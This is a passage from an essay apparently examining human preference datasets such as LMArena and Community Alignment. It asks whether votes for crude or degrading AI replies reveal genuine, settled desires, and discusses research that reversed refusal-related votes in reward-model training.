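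People can also have innocent reasons to vote for such a story. They may enjoy reading about things they don't want to happen, as readers of murder mysteries do. LMArena exists for comparing models, and some visitors were probably curious about what they could get a model to write. It also isn't obvious that sexual roleplay is base. Many people who would call the dog story degrading see nothing wrong with an ordinary erotic one.

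Movva and colleagues describe many of these votes as unsafe or misaligned. To test the effect of overruling them, they trained one reward model on the original votes and others after reversing up to 1,000 of the votes in which the refusal feature was strongest. Accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 8.9% with the original votes to 46.2% with 1,000 reversed, while performance on other tasks hardly changed. Guessing would give 25%. Reversing the votes also moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points in LMArena's ranking, which suggests that a developer can raise a model's ranking by making it refuse less.

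The researchers may well have been sensible to replace the voters' choices with their own judgment of which reply should have won, but doing so doesn't correct anybody's ignorance. The safety score also doesn't separate requests that could hurt other people from requests that are only crude, so the improvement doesn't show whether fulfilling the crude requests was bad for the people who made them.

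The name of a feature can also suggest the wrong desire. In Community Alignment, another of the seven datasets, mentioning sustainability lowered a reply's win rate by 34 points. The raters apparently disliked the irrelevance of these mentions rather than concern for the environment. About three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and Movva and colleagues found that the topic kept appearing where nobody had asked about it, as when someone wanted ideas for a formal outfit and got a lecture on renting clothes. A vote for a crude joke could be just as misleading if the other reply was dull or didn't answer the question.

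### What nobody has measured

Belittling other people, which is what the viewer enjoys, hardly appears in these results. The two Reddit features come closest, but their effects are small and point in opposite directions. Of the 25 features that Movva and colleagues could describe in the Reddit data, only 12 reliably predicted people's choices.

That is weak evidence that few people want to see others belittled. A dataset can reveal a preference only if the two replies being compared differ in the relevant way, and developers' models rarely produce mockery unless asked. With 32 features for a whole dataset, the method would also probably miss a taste that affects one comparison in a thousand, so the viewer could have voted every night for a year without his taste showing up as a feature.

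Pairwise votes also leave out most of what we would need to know about a desire. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that a comparison doesn't record why someone chose a reply, how strongly they preferred it, or whether they were expressing a personal wish or a view about the public good.

Researchers would need to follow individuals to learn whether such a desire is settled. Of the seven datasets, only Community Alignment has enough ratings from each person for this. Movva and colleagues used it to estimate how much each feature's effect varies between raters. Raters differed most, by far, over whether a reply used paragraphs or bulleted lists, and an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Nobody has done the same for sexual content, cruelty or mockery.

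None of these studies gave people relevant facts about something arguably base, then asked whether they still wanted it and whether it was worth wanting. Part of this would be fairly easy. Some raters in Community Alignment wrote down their reasons, and LMArena could ask for reasons too. LMArena could also invite voters who chose a degrading reply to read about the effects of such material and compare the same pair again a month after their first vote. It could then ask them whether their choice was worth wanting.
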